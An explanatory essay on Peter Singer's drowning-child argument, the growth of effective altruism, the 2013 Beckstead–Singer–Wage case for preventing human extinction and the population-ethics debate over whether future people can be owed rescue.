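# Peter Singer, effective altruism and human extinction: from the drowning child to AI safety

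## What does the drowning-child argument say, and how did effective altruism grow from it?

In 1972, the Australian moral philosopher Peter Singer argued that people in rich countries have a duty to give away much of the money they spend on themselves, because that money could keep other people alive. His essay's example of a child drowning in a shallow pond has become one of the best-known thought experiments in ethics. The essay also helped inspire effective altruism, a movement whose followers use evidence and reasoning to find how money and careers can do the most good.

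The first organisations to build on Singer's argument compared charities that fight disease and poverty. In 2013 Singer, Nick Beckstead and Matt Wage argued that preventing human extinction matters enormously, and much of the movement's money has since gone to reducing risks from artificial intelligence. Philosophers and donors disagree about whether the argument for saving a drowning child also supports this shift.

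### The argument of 1972

Singer was writing in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had made destitute refugees of at least nine million people from East Bengal, now Bangladesh. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and donors of every kind had given about £65 million. Britain, one of the more generous countries, had given £14.75 million, while its share of the unrecoverable development costs of Concorde, the supersonic airliner, had already passed £275 million. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, used these figures to show that the deaths were avoidable and that the money existed. His argument does not depend on Bengal, though. An online *Study Guide* to the essay divides it into four premises, and in that order the argument runs roughly like this:

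1. It is bad when people suffer and die for want of food, shelter or medical care.
2. People in rich countries can prevent some of this by giving money to relief organisations.
3. They can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance.
4. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
5. Therefore people in rich countries ought to give, and they do wrong if they don't.

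The argument depends mostly on step 4, the rescue principle. Singer illustrates it with someone who walks past a pond, sees a child drowning and could easily wade in. He ought to rescue the child, because muddying his clothes is insignificant compared with a child's death.

Singer gave a strong and a moderate version of the principle. The version in the list is the strong one. The moderate version applies only to "something very bad", and it does not require us to act if we would have to sacrifice "anything morally significant", even something far less important than the evil we could prevent. The two differ greatly in practice. Under the strong version, I must keep giving until a further gift would cause me and my dependents as much suffering as it relieved, which would leave us living not much better than the refugees. The moderate version may perhaps let me stop earlier, since reducing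 my family to that level could itself be significantly bad. Singer thought the strong version correct. He offered the moderate one because it is enough to support his conclusion about famine, and he believed that even it would require enough giving to slow the consumer society down and perhaps end it.

Singer defends two consequences of this argument. Distance makes no moral difference, so a neighbour's child ten yards away has no stronger claim to help than a stranger in Bengal. The number of other people who could help doesn't matter either, because someone who finds idle onlookers at the pond still has to go in. The most plausible case for the contrary view is that nobody owes more than £5, because the relief fund would have enough if everyone in comfortable circumstances gave that much. Singer replies that not everyone will give £5, so a person who gives more will prevent suffering that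 would otherwise happen.

On Singer's account, giving money to famine relief is a duty rather than charity, which is admirable but optional. It is therefore wrong to buy new clothes merely to look well dressed when the money could have prevented a death. Singer knew that hardly anyone judges their friends this way. He answered that how people actually assign blame is no evidence against the principle, and that a critic has to reject the principle itself or find a flaw in the reasoning.

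### What the wording commits Singer to

"Prevent" is one of several terms in Singer's principle that are easy to apply to the drowning child but harder to apply to human extinction. Singer says the principle requires us to prevent bad things, not to promote good ones, and would have no application in a world without preventable evils. By "sacrificing" something comparable, he means causing something else as bad, doing something wrong in itself, or failing to promote a moral good of similar importance. Promoting a great good can therefore excuse someone from a rescue, but the principle doesn't require anyone to promote it. If humanity died out, much of the loss would consist of happy lives that never began. Singer did not say in 1972 whether averting that loss would count as preventing an evil or as promoting a good.

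Singer did not define "something bad" either. He started from the claim that deaths by starvation are bad, and expected nearly everyone to agree, whatever their reasons. In the pond example, drowning is bad for a particular child. The phrase could also cover events that are bad for nobody in particular, if there are any, but the essay gives no way to decide whether it does.

Singer's principle also applies only when preventing the harm is "in our power". The passer-by can be almost certain of getting the child out. Singer defended the comparison with Bengal partly by arguing that relief organisations had experts in place who could direct a gift there almost as effectively as the donor could help someone on his own street. He conceded that if we really were better placed to help people nearby, we would have a reason to help them first. So distance matters only when it affects how reliably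 we can help. Singer did not say how likely a rescue has to be before it counts as "in our power".

The word "sacrifice" raises a further difficulty, because a donor with a limited budget who pays to prevent one evil gives up the chance to prevent another. Singer considered one such case. Some people held that famine relief without population control only postpones starvation to the next generation. He replied that if they were right, donors should pay for population control instead, as the best long-run means of preventing famine. Elsewhere in the essay he described the duty as preventing "as much suffering as we can". That already requires donors to compare ways of giving, although Singer had no figures for making the comparison.

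### From a duty to a programme

Anyone who accepted the argument in 1972 still had to guess which charity to give to. Charities' own claims were little help. Nothing But Nets, an American campaign against malaria, told donors that a $10 bed net could save a life and that $100 would therefore save ten. GiveWell (2017) uses this example to explain why donors cannot take such prices at face value. GiveWell is a research organisation that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started in 2007 to estimate what charities achieve per dollar.

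The slogan misleads mainly because most children who receive a net would have survived without it. The same is true of medicine. GiveWell (2024) analysed a grant to a charity, the Malaria Consortium, in Nigeria, where $3,000 paid for 2,189 monthly courses of preventive malaria treatment. The whole grant covered more than 4.6 million monthly courses, and GiveWell expected it to save a little over 2,000 lives. That is about 2,300 courses for each death averted, so saving a life costs thousands of dollars even though each course costs only a dollar or two.

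GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, puts the cost of saving a life at between $3,500 and $5,500, depending on the programme:

| Programme | Charity | Cost of delivery | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | Helen Keller Intl | $2 per child per year | $3,500 |
| Preventive malaria medicine | Malaria Consortium | $7 per child | $4,000 |
| Cash incentives for infant vaccination | New Incentives | $146 per additional infant vaccinated | $4,500 |
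| Mosquito nets | Against Malaria Foundation | $6 per net | $5,500 |

These are averages over grants from 2022 to 2024. GiveWell (2021), in a methods page revised in November 2025, says that it rounds each cost per life to the nearest $500 and that individual grants differ widely from the average. Two grants it made in March 2024 for the same malaria medicine cost about $3,500 per life in Borno, Nigeria, and $6,500 in Togo. GiveWell also expects its grants to become less cost-effective over time, because it fills the most cost-effective gaps first. Its models include moral judgements as well as data, such as how much a rise in a poor family's income is worth compared with an averted death. In September 2026 GiveWell still called its cost-effectiveness estimates "extremely rough" and warned readers against taking them literally. A few thousand dollars per life is a reasonable estimate from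 the evidence, but the ranking of the four programmes is much less reliable, and GiveWell does not treat the cheapest on average as the best place for the next donation.

Even a rough price for saving a life makes steps 2 and 3 of the list more concrete, because many people in rich countries can afford it every year. William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, told Mounk in the podcast interview *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism* that anyone who pulled a child from a lake would remember it as a heroic moment, and that a donor can do the equivalent every year. By late 2026, GiveWell estimated that donors had given over $3.5 billion to the organisations it recommends and that those donations will save over 430,000 lives. The second figure comes from GiveWell's own models, so it is as uncertain as they are.

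Other organisations recruited donors. In 2009 Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, a community of people who pledge to give away a substantial part of their income. In its first year 64 people joined and pledged $21 million between them. Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer* credits the essay with inspiring the modern effective giving movement. Singer published a book, *The Life You Can Save*, in 2009, and also helped to found an organisation of the same name, which encourages people to give to effective charities working against extreme poverty. In *Peter Singer on being provocative, EA, how his moral views have changed* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2019), Singer said that the organisation had relied on volunteers and achieved little until Charlie Bresler, who had read the book, volunteered to run it.

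Effective altruism was under way before it had a name. In February 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd launched 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, and that summer the Oxford group decided to put it and Giving What We Can under one legal entity. They needed a name for the new charity and a word for the people they were trying to recruit. Their best term so far was the joking "super-hardcore do-gooder". In December 2011 they voted for "Centre for Effective Altruism", which they did not intend as a public brand. The phrase had already appeared in 2003, when a contributor used it on a wiki for people interested in superhuman AI. In March 2012 Kaufman's blog post *A Name for a Movement?* listed eight names then in circulation and leaned towards "Smart Giving" or "Effective Giving". By February 2013 he was reporting that the community seemed to have settled on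 "Effective Altruism". Singer's TED talk on the subject, which went online that May, introduced the name to a far larger audience.

Effective altruism has a different aim from Singer's 1972 argument. Singer's principle concerns what we must do about bad things. MacAskill, in his conversation with Mounk, describes effective altruism as asking how a person can do the most good with their time or money, and then doing it. This description doesn't include a duty, and it covers promoting good as well as preventing harm. Someone could accept Singer's duty but dislike the aim of doing the most good, or take up the project without believing that those who decline it do wrong. MacAskill also says that donors can do even more good through work that is hard to measure than through a few thousand dollars' worth of nets or medicine. The effects of trying to prevent human extinction are among the hardest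 to measure.

### Terms in the debate about extinction

Extinction risk is the chance that humanity dies out. Existential risk is the chance of extinction or of any other permanent, drastic loss of the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could overthrow might be an existential catastrophe even if people survived.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, and strong longtermism is the view that it is the top priority. Arguments for either view often rely on expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. For example, a donation with a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving 5,000 people, and otherwise no effect, saves five lives in expectation. Anyone who ranks options by expected lives saved will therefore prefer it to a donation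 that is certain to save four.

How much the future counts depends partly on how one thinks about people who may never exist. On the total view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains. On the person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. If a couple could have a happy child without making anyone else better or worse off, the world with the child would be better on the total view, but on the person-affecting view the world without the child would be no worse, because it would be worse for no one. People who hold either view can agree that extinction would be terrible for those it killed, but they disagree about whether it would also be worse because later generations would never be born.

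## What did Beckstead, Singer and Wage argue in 2013?

In *Preventing human extinction*, Beckstead, Singer and Wage (2013) argued that reducing the risk of extinction by even a very small amount would be very good, mainly for the sake of future generations. Singer thus sided with those who think that extinction would be worse because these generations would never live. He posted the essay on a blog for effective altruists on 19 August 2013.

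His co-authors were both at the start of their careers. Nick Beckstead had finished a doctorate in philosophy at Rutgers University that May. Matt Wage had studied philosophy at Princeton, where he took a class with Singer. According to Boyer, in *Bioethicist Peter Singer Explains Why You Should Make Donations That Save Lives*, Wage (class of 2012) gave up plans to study at Oxford and took a job on Wall Street. He wanted to donate his salary, an approach effective altruists call earning to give. The World's *How to put the charity back in charity* (2015) reported that he gave away about half his income, a six-figure sum, each year.

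### The steps of the argument

The authors don't number their premises, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. There is some risk that humanity will die out in the next couple of centuries.
2. We can probably reduce this risk.
3. We can measure how bad a risk is by multiplying the probability of the outcome by how bad the outcome would be.
4. Extinction would be extremely bad, above all because there would be no future generations.
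5. Therefore reducing the risk of extinction, even by a very small amount, would be very good.

For step 1, they first put the chance that an asteroid big enough to cause extinction will hit the Earth this century at about one in a million. They then list engineered diseases, nuclear war, extreme climate change and "dangerous future technologies" as other threats, but give no probability for any of these or for extinction from all causes together. A risk above zero is enough for step 1, but nobody could decide how much to spend on reducing the risk without some idea of its size.

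Beckstead, Singer and Wage support step 2 by listing precautions that people have already taken. Governments got through the cold war and cut their stocks of nuclear weapons. Astronomers have tracked most of the large asteroids near the Earth, and an early warning could leave time to deflect one. Some states have built bunkers where a government could keep working after a disaster, and health authorities watch for new epidemics. The authors call the response to climate change so far "lamentably inadequate". They infer that we could improve on all of these measures and so reduce the risk further.

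This is good evidence that people can prepare for catastrophes, but weaker evidence that the preparations have made extinction much less likely, because nobody can observe the extinctions they may have averted. Beckstead, Singer and Wage admitted that it was hard to identify particular projects worth supporting, and they knew of no thorough comparison of the possible strategies. They therefore recommended, as a first step, researching the risks and ways to reduce them, or funding other people to do so.

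Beckstead, Singer and Wage defend step 3 with the example of a nuclear reactor. If the risk of a meltdown were 1 in 1,000, no sane person would dismiss it as too small to worry about. The example shows that a low probability doesn't justify ignoring a catastrophe, but a donor also needs to know how much a gift would lower that probability. A reactor's operators may be able to remove most of a 1-in-1,000 risk by repairing a valve. Someone who gives $5,000 to pandemic research might change the chance of extinction by less than one in a billion, and it is much less obvious that a sane person would worry about a change that small.

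The multiplication in step 3 is an expected-value calculation. Beckstead, Singer and Wage don't work through a case, but their figures are enough for a rough one. About seven billion people were alive in 2013, so a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. Suppose that, without the asteroid, another 100 billion people would have lived. The same chance then also amounts to an expected loss of 100,000 future lives, and the number grows with every further generation that humanity would have had. Most of the argument's force therefore comes from step 4.

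### Why the authors count people who would never live

Beckstead, Singer and Wage argue that extinction would probably mean painful deaths for billions of people, but that the loss of all future generations would be far worse. They believe that future generations matter just as much as ours, and that there could be so many that their combined value greatly exceeds that of everyone alive today.

They use the example of Toba, a supervolcano that erupted about 70,000 years ago. They report that many scientists believe the eruption caused a volcanic winter that nearly wiped out our ancestors. They ask the reader to suppose that this is true, and then to imagine that the eruption had killed everyone. About 3,000 generations and 100 billion lives have followed it. The suffering of the eruption's victims would plausibly have been trivial compared with the loss of all those lives and everything people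 have achieved in them. We are now in the same position as Toba's survivors, but with far more ahead of us, because the Earth could remain habitable for another billion years. That is more than 14,000 times as long as the period since the eruption, and people who settled in space might last even longer.

The comparison depends on how we react to it, and it works equally well even if Toba never came close to killing everyone. The 100 billion include us and everyone we have ever known, so we find it hard to say that nothing would have been lost if they had never lived. Yet if the eruption had killed our ancestors, none of us would have been around to miss anything. One reader made this objection in a comment beneath the essay, arguing that future people don't exist yet and so have nothing to lose.

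Beckstead, Singer and Wage had tried to answer in advance the objection that non-existence cannot be bad for people who never exist, so causing people to exist cannot benefit them. They describe a woman who knows that any child she conceives in the next few months will suffer from several painful diseases and die very young. Conceiving now would obviously be bad for the child, so existence can be bad for someone. If existence can never be good for anyone, then it appears to be wrong to have children at all, because every child runs some risk of a bad life and no possible benefit outweighs that risk. The philosophers Arthur Schopenhauer and David Benatar accept this conclusion. Beckstead, Singer and Wage reject it, and conclude that bringing people into existence can be good when they have a reasonable chance of a happy life. Even if existence can be a benefit, we may not owe it to anyone.

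Singer had approached the subject from the opposite direction in June 2010, when the New York Times published his opinion piece "Should This Be the Last Generation?". It caused a small scandal among religious writers. Christianity Today's *Peter Singer’s Swan Song* (2010) reduced it to the question of why we don't make ourselves the last generation on earth, and suggested that Singer might have outdone himself. WORLD's *To breed or not to breed?*, also hostile, took it as an attack on human reproduction. But the headline was a question, and in 2013 Beckstead, Singer and Wage firmly answered no.

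In their last paragraph, they argue that extinction would also be bad because it would end the story of evolution that led to intelligent life, and with it the moral and intellectual progress of the last couple of centuries, which they expect to continue and accelerate. Someone could regret that loss without believing that existence benefits anybody.

### The fuller case in Beckstead's dissertation

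Three months before the essay appeared, Beckstead (2013) had defended a bolder thesis in his doctoral dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, in which he thanked Wage for written comments. He argued that what matters most for the world, in expectation, is doing what is best for the general course of our descendants' development over millions, billions and trillions of years. Preventing extinction is one way to do this. Another is to make a lasting change in a civilisation that would survive anyway, for example by teaching the next generation slightly better moral values.

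The idea that the deaths would not be the main loss goes back at least to Derek Parfit, a British philosopher who gave Beckstead comments on the dissertation. In his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared peace with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99 per cent of the world's population and another that kills everyone. Most people think the greater difference is between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because only the second would end human history, which may have barely begun.

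Beckstead put rough numbers on that history. He thought that nobody could reasonably give less than a 1 per cent chance to humanity, or intelligent descendants of humanity, surviving for a billion years. If they do survive that long, he allowed at least a further 1 per cent chance that they will settle around other stars and last for about 100 trillion years. The expected length of the future is then at least:

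1/100 × 1/100 × 100 trillion years = 10 billion years

(The dissertation has 10 trillion in this line, evidently a slip, since only 100 trillion gives his answer.) On this estimate, an action that made the future one millionth better would be worth as much as 10,000 years of civilisation, which is longer than civilisation has lasted.

Beckstead knew that the two 1 per cent figures were guesses. He chose them as conservative numbers because he thought a lower figure would require more certainty about the future than anyone has. This reasoning cannot apply to every distant scenario that is hard to rule out. If a few hundred incompatible scenarios each had a probability of at least 1 per cent, their probabilities would add up to more than one.

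To get from a long future to a valuable one, Beckstead used four assumptions:

| Assumption | What it means |
|---|---|
| Additionality | A period in which people live good lives goes better than a period in which nothing of value happens. |
| Period Independence | How much a good period adds to history does not depend on what happens in other periods. |
| Temporal Impartiality | The value of a period does not depend on when it occurs. |
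| Risk Neutrality | The value of an uncertain prospect equals its expected value. |

He defended Period Independence with a story about an asteroid. World leaders decide, mainly for the sake of future generations, that a system for deflecting asteroids is well worth its cost. Scientists then discover that people in an inaccessible region of space and time planted life on Earth, and that these people were very numerous and lived wonderful lives. It would be odd for the leaders to decide that the system now mattered much less because the universe had already contained so much happiness. If that would be a mistake, a better past does not make our future less valuable.

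The 2013 essay relies on much the same assumptions without setting them out. Beckstead, Singer and Wage assume something like Temporal Impartiality when they write that future generations matter just as much as ours, and Risk Neutrality when they multiply probability by harm. Adding up the generations is hard to justify without Period Independence. Beckstead spent several chapters on objections to these assumptions and did not claim to have answered them all. He showed that the assumptions lead to a paradox about tiny probabilities of enormous goods, for which he had no solution. He wrote that he did not have great confidence in his thesis, but that it could well be true and deserved more credence than most thoughtful people gave it.

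Beckstead also thought it more plausible that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal. Saving a life has effects that spread through other lives and into the future, and he thought these effects may be larger in rich countries, where workers are more productive and there is more innovation. Readers who came to the subject through the drowning child would find this conclusion startling, and the essay he wrote with Singer and Wage does not include it.

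### What the essay leaves out

Beckstead, Singer and Wage don't mention the pond or Singer's 1972 essay, though they include a bracketed link to the website of The Life You Can Save when they bring up the global poor. They don't mention artificial intelligence either, although "dangerous future technologies" might include it. The essay therefore supports work on AI safety only for someone who already has other reasons to think that AI could cause extinction.

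They also decline to rank extinction risk against other causes. They ask how high a priority reducing the risk should be, how much we should spend on it, and where it fits among the other things we should be doing, such as helping the global poor. They also ask whether the best way to reduce the risk might be to improve the lives of people alive today, so that they are better able to deal with the problem themselves. They call these questions important and hard, but say they won't try to address them.

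Beckstead went further than the essay in an undated dissertation proposal, *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, which ranked reducing existential risk as probably the most urgent global priority, above the most cost-effective health programmes in developing countries. He argued that this ranking follows if we accept that future people matter, that additional generations don't count for less and less, that future benefits need no discount, and that we should maximise expected value even in one-off gambles with a low probability and high stakes. To escape the paradox about tiny probabilities, he proposed an upper limit on how good an outcome can be, and admitted that this limit made the ranking less clear, though still plausible. The essay does not make this ranking. In it, Singer endorsed the claim that extinction would be extremely bad, which does not by itself imply that donors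 should stop buying bed nets.

### What it would take to extend the rescue principle

Singer's 1972 principle concerns duty, whereas the argument he made with Beckstead and Wage in 2013 is mostly about value. They conclude that reducing the risk of extinction would be "very good", and something can be very good without being anyone's duty. In his dissertation, Beckstead expressly set aside the questions of whose responsibility the far future is and how much the present generation must sacrifice for it, which are the questions Singer had pressed on his readers in 1972. People often present the concern with extinction as the drowning-child argument applied on a larger scale, but that is an interpretation that Beckstead, Singer and Wage did not offer in 2013.

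One sentence in the essay is phrased as a duty. Beckstead, Singer and Wage write that when there is some risk of a truly catastrophic outcome and we can reduce it "at an acceptable cost", we should do so. This resembles the rescue principle and is the best evidence in the text for treating the essay as an extension of it. But they don't say what makes a cost acceptable. It could be as much as the strong version of Singer's principle demands, or only a small item in a government's budget.

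The rescue principle can still yield a duty to reduce extinction risk, and then to support AI safety, but only with the help of further premises:

1. The absence of future people is something bad, and averting it counts as preventing an evil rather than promoting a good.
2. The lives that extinction would rule out would be good enough, on the whole, for their absence to be a loss.
3. Making extinction slightly less likely counts as preventing something that it is in our power to prevent.
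4. The size of the loss makes up for the smallness of the chance, as it does in an expected-value calculation.
5. What donors give up, including the lives that the same money could save through aid, is not of comparable moral importance.
6. Donors can find work that actually lowers the risk.
7. In the case of AI, advanced systems are a serious threat to human survival, safety work can reduce that threat, and the survival of the AI systems themselves would not make up for the loss of humanity.

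The essay's argument that existence can be a benefit is relevant to premise 1 but doesn't establish it. If the argument works, it is good to bring happy people into existence. But Singer's principle doesn't require us to promote good things, so someone could accept the argument and still deny that they owe future people anything. A utilitarian thinks we should bring about as much well-being as possible, and so would accept a duty to promote good things. But that duty then depends on utilitarianism, whereas Singer had offered the rescue principle to people who are not utilitarians.

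There may be a way around premise 1. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen points out that philosophers give different explanations of why preventing extinction matters. Some appeal to the number of flourishing lives the future could hold, as Beckstead, Singer and Wage mainly do. Others think we should conserve valuable things that already exist, including humanity. Losing something that exists seems more like an evil than missing out on a benefit does, so this second view fits Singer's 1972 wording better. But on this view the value at stake need not grow with the number of future generations, so one could no longer count on 100 billion lives, or a billion years, to outweigh a very small probability.

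Premise 2 is also open to doubt. Mogensen notes that not everyone is sure that human extinction would be regrettable. Beckstead listed as an open question whether the expected value of the future is negative, though he tended to think it positive because human well-being has risen for centuries. The essay gives similar grounds for optimism. A few centuries of progress are a reason for hope, but they are a very small sample for judging the next billion years.

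Someone who rejects premise 1 can still have strong reasons to prevent extinction. In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) approaches the question as a contractualist, who tests conduct by principles that no one affected could reasonably reject. She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people suffering or death, and traumatise them psychologically. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two, which concern harms to existing people. Like the child in the pond, these are real people who stand to lose their lives. Beckstead, Singer and Wage had described such deaths as, by far, not the worst thing about extinction.

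## Can we owe rescue to people who do not yet exist?

Under Singer's rescue principle, we should prevent bad things from happening. Drowning would be bad for the child in his pond because she would lose the rest of her life. But it is hard to say for whom it would be bad if a happy life never began, since a child who is never conceived has no life to lose.

Suppose engineers discover that a dam will burst in eighty years and drown a village of young people unless someone repairs it now. None of the victims exists yet, but they will have lives to lose when the dam bursts, so we can owe them the repair in much the same way as we owe the drowning child a rescue. They count even on the person-affecting view, provided that they will exist whether or not we repair the dam. Extinction is harder because it would prevent later generations from existing at all, not because those generations are distant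 in time. Anyone who thinks we owe them a rescue must think that we can rescue people from never existing.

### Can existence be a benefit?

Beckstead, Singer and Wage thought that existence can benefit people, and their argument has four steps:

1. A short, miserable life is bad for the child who lives it, so existence can be bad for someone.
2. If existence could be bad for people but never good for them, it would always be wrong to have children.
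3. It is not always wrong to have children.
4. Therefore existence can be good for people.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the first three steps. Hardly anyone disputes step 1. Benatar rejects step 3, and most other critics would reject step 2.

Singer had used a shorter version for years in *Practical Ethics*, a textbook first published in 1979. McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, quotes the passage, in which Singer observes that we seem to do something bad if we knowingly create a miserable being, and that it is then hard to explain why we don't do something good when we knowingly create a happy one. This is a challenge rather than a proof, and several philosophers have tried to supply the explanation.

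Most of them defend the procreation asymmetry, the claim that we have reason not to create miserable lives but no matching reason to create happy ones. *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* credits the philosopher Jan Narveson with formulating it first, in 1967. Narveson thought that a utilitarian principle should be about affecting people for the better, not simply increasing happiness. If happiness matters only because it matters to somebody, we have no reason to create people just so that there will be more of it. Parfit, who replied to both Narveson and Singer in 1976, reported that Narveson found the total view repugnant and wanted to avoid it.

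In *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (2014) and *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (2020), Johann Frick tries to explain why the two halves of the asymmetry belong together. He compares creating people with making promises. If I have promised to drive you to the airport, I have a reason to do it. I have no reason to make promises just so that I can keep them, but I have a reason not to make a promise that I know I will break. Frick thinks that our reasons to make people's lives go well are similarly conditional, and apply only if the people exist. A couple who have no child therefore leave no demand unmet, but they would create one that they could not meet if they had a miserable child.

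Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, find Frick's account more plausible than earlier ones but criticise its explanation. *Against Conditional Beneficence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Frick equivocates about what it means for a reason to concern states of affairs rather than people. The comparison with promising also seems weak on the point that matters most here. Keeping a promise mainly avoids a wrong, and a world with more kept promises isn't obviously better, but a happy life seems to be good for the person who lives it.

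Step 2 can fail even if Frick is mistaken. It depends on the idea that if a child's happiness gives us no reason to create the child, it cannot make up for the risk of misery that every child runs. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, denies this by separating reasons that require an act from reasons that only permit it. A broken arm can make it permissible not to swim out to someone in difficulty, without making it wrong to try. On Pummer's view, the suffering in a life can require us not to create it, while the happiness can permit us to create it but never require us to. A couple whose child will probably be happy may therefore have the child despite the risk, or decide against it. Pummer's view may even allow that existence can be good for people, but it rules out a duty to create them for that reason, and the rescue principle would need such a duty.

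There is a version of step 2 for humanity as a whole. If people go on having children, some of the billions to come will certainly be miserable. On the procreation asymmetry their misery counts against creating them, and the happiness of the others seems to count for nothing, so it looks as though humanity ought to die out. Mogensen argues that this doesn't follow. He uses cases like these, where the numbers stand for well-being over a lifetime and a life below zero is not worth living:

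| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | never exists | never exists |
| B | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 5 | −1 | 5 |

C is plausibly better than B, because Csaba gains four units and Beom-seok loses only two. If so, anything better than C is also better than B. But according to the asymmetry, A is not better than B, since B only adds two lives worth living. So A is not better than C, even though C differs from A only by adding one miserable life and one happy one.

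The argument for dying out depends on the premise that a bad thing and a neutral thing add up to something bad. People who accept the asymmetry have independent grounds for denying this. They have to say that adding a happy life is neutral but can still cancel the badness of something else, a kind of neutrality the philosopher John Broome calls "greedy". Broome finds this so implausible that he denies that adding happy lives is neutral, while others accept that it is neutral in this way.

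Benatar accepts that we should stop having children. He holds that the absence of pain is good even if there is nobody to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is not bad unless somebody is deprived of it. Existence therefore has a disadvantage for anyone who ever suffers, and its pleasures are no advantage over never existing. Mogensen finds a flaw in this inference that doesn't depend on disputing these claims. Suppose one life has two periods, each containing a mild pleasure worth one unit and no pain. Benatar says that this life is no worse than never existing. A second life has a pleasure worth five units in the first period and a pain worth one unit in the second. The second life is surely better than the first, so it cannot be worse than never existing either, yet Benatar says that it is. To avoid the contradiction, he would have to deny that anyone is ever better off for accepting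 a little pain in return for much greater happiness at another time.

Beckstead, Singer and Wage are probably right, against Benatar, that having children isn't always wrong. But someone can accept this and still deny that existence is a benefit. Existence may still be a benefit, and many people will find that view more natural than greedy neutrality or permitting reasons, but they will need another argument for it.

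### The total and prior existence views in *Practical Ethics*

Singer had long been looking for such an argument, partly because of a dispute over the Victorian essayist Leslie Stephen's claim that nobody gains more from the demand for bacon than the pig, since there would be no pigs without it. Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, an excerpt from the third edition of *Practical Ethics*, describes two views a utilitarian might take. On the total view, a farmer who kills a contented pig can make up for the loss by breeding another. On what Singer calls the prior existence view, a utilitarian form of the person-affecting view, the new pig does not make up for the loss, because it exists only if the farmer chooses to breed it.

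In the first edition, Singer tentatively suggested using the total view for animals that are not self-aware and the prior existence view for beings that are. He dropped this in the second edition, and by the third he had concluded that the prior existence view was "clearly not adequate", mainly because of examples he took from Parfit.

In one example Singer discusses, a pregnant woman refuses a harmless pill that would cure a defect in her fetus. A second woman, who is not yet pregnant, refuses to wait three months before conceiving, although any child she conceives now will have the same defect and a later child would not. Both children have lives worth living. The first child can complain that she would have been better off if her mother had taken the pill, but the second has no such complaint, because a different child would have existed if her mother had waited. Most of us think that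 the second woman also does wrong, and Singer thinks we can explain this only by giving weight to the child she could have had. He makes the same point about climate change. A policy of burning cheap fuel would change who meets whom, and therefore who exists in the twenty-third century. If those people have lives worth living, we have made nobody worse off, yet the policy still seems wrong.

The examples show that the quality of possible lives can matter when we choose which people will exist, but not that we have a reason to create somebody rather than nobody. McMahan compares saving a 20-year-old who will then live to 80 with creating a person who will live to 60. Both add sixty years of good life, but he finds it difficult to believe that the reasons for them are equally strong. He also points out that Parfit never inferred from cases like the two women that we have a reason to create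 a happy person rather than no one. Preventing extinction involves this choice between somebody and nobody, since it determines how many people will exist as well as which ones.

At this time Singer was still a preference utilitarian, so he thought we should satisfy preferences rather than maximise pleasure. He proposed that creating a preference is like entering a debit in a ledger, and that satisfying it only cancels the debit. This would explain the procreation asymmetry, because a miserable child is a debit we cannot cancel, while a happy child just brings the account back to zero. But nobody satisfies every preference, so on this view even the best life would leave a small debit, and it would have been better if none of us had existed. Singer treated this as a serious objection, and two years later he used a similar conclusion against people who deny that existence can be a benefit.

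Singer answered this question in 2011 by comparing two imaginary universes. In one there is never any sentient life. In the other, several billion people lead rich lives full of love, work, knowledge and art, though they die and cannot satisfy all their desires. Singer thought the second universe was obviously better, but admitted that he could hardly persuade anyone who disagreed. He concluded that some things have value independently of anyone's preferences. He also warned that our universe, unlike the imagined one, may contain more misery than happiness. The 2013 essay is much more hopeful.

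In the same chapter, Singer wrote that we have no obligation to bring more beings into existence merely because they would be able to satisfy most of their preferences. We have a reason to give thirsty people water, but not to make people thirsty so that we can give it to them. He thought the value of a peopled universe could be another reason to create people, but admitted he didn't know how to weigh this impersonal value against the preferences of people who already exist.

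McMahan thinks this leaves Singer with a dilemma. If impersonal value can outweigh a person's preferences, it could justify killing someone who wants to live in order to create enough happy replacements. If it can never outweigh them, it cannot make up for the frustrated preferences that every new life contains, and having children is wrong after all. Singer has since given up preference utilitarianism for the view that pleasure is what matters. McMahan doubts this helps, because the problem comes from counting the value of possible lives impersonally, whatever makes those lives valuable.

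### What each side has to accept

The best-known objection to the total view is what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Suppose that 10 billion people have wonderful lives, each worth 100 units of well-being, for a total of one trillion. Two trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at one unit each, would have twice as much well-being in total. On the total view, the second population is better, and however good the first population's lives are, a large enough second population would still be better. Parfit imagined the people in the second population as never suffering but having only muzak and potatoes.

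Mogensen describes one way to avoid this, a version of the total view that compares higher goods first and uses lower pleasures only to break ties. On this view, no amount of a lower pleasure such as muzak can outweigh one flourishing life. But the view also implies that one such life could make up for any number of lives with slightly negative welfare.

The total view also makes the rescue principle harder to accept in a more ordinary case. A couple could raise a happy child with a real but bearable sacrifice, but they prefer not to. If the absence of a happy life were as bad as a death, the strong version of Singer's principle would seem to require them to have the child, and then perhaps several more. A utilitarian can answer that their time and money would do more good elsewhere. That may well be right, but the couple's freedom not to have the child would then depend on how cheaply they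 could do good in other ways, such as by buying bed nets.

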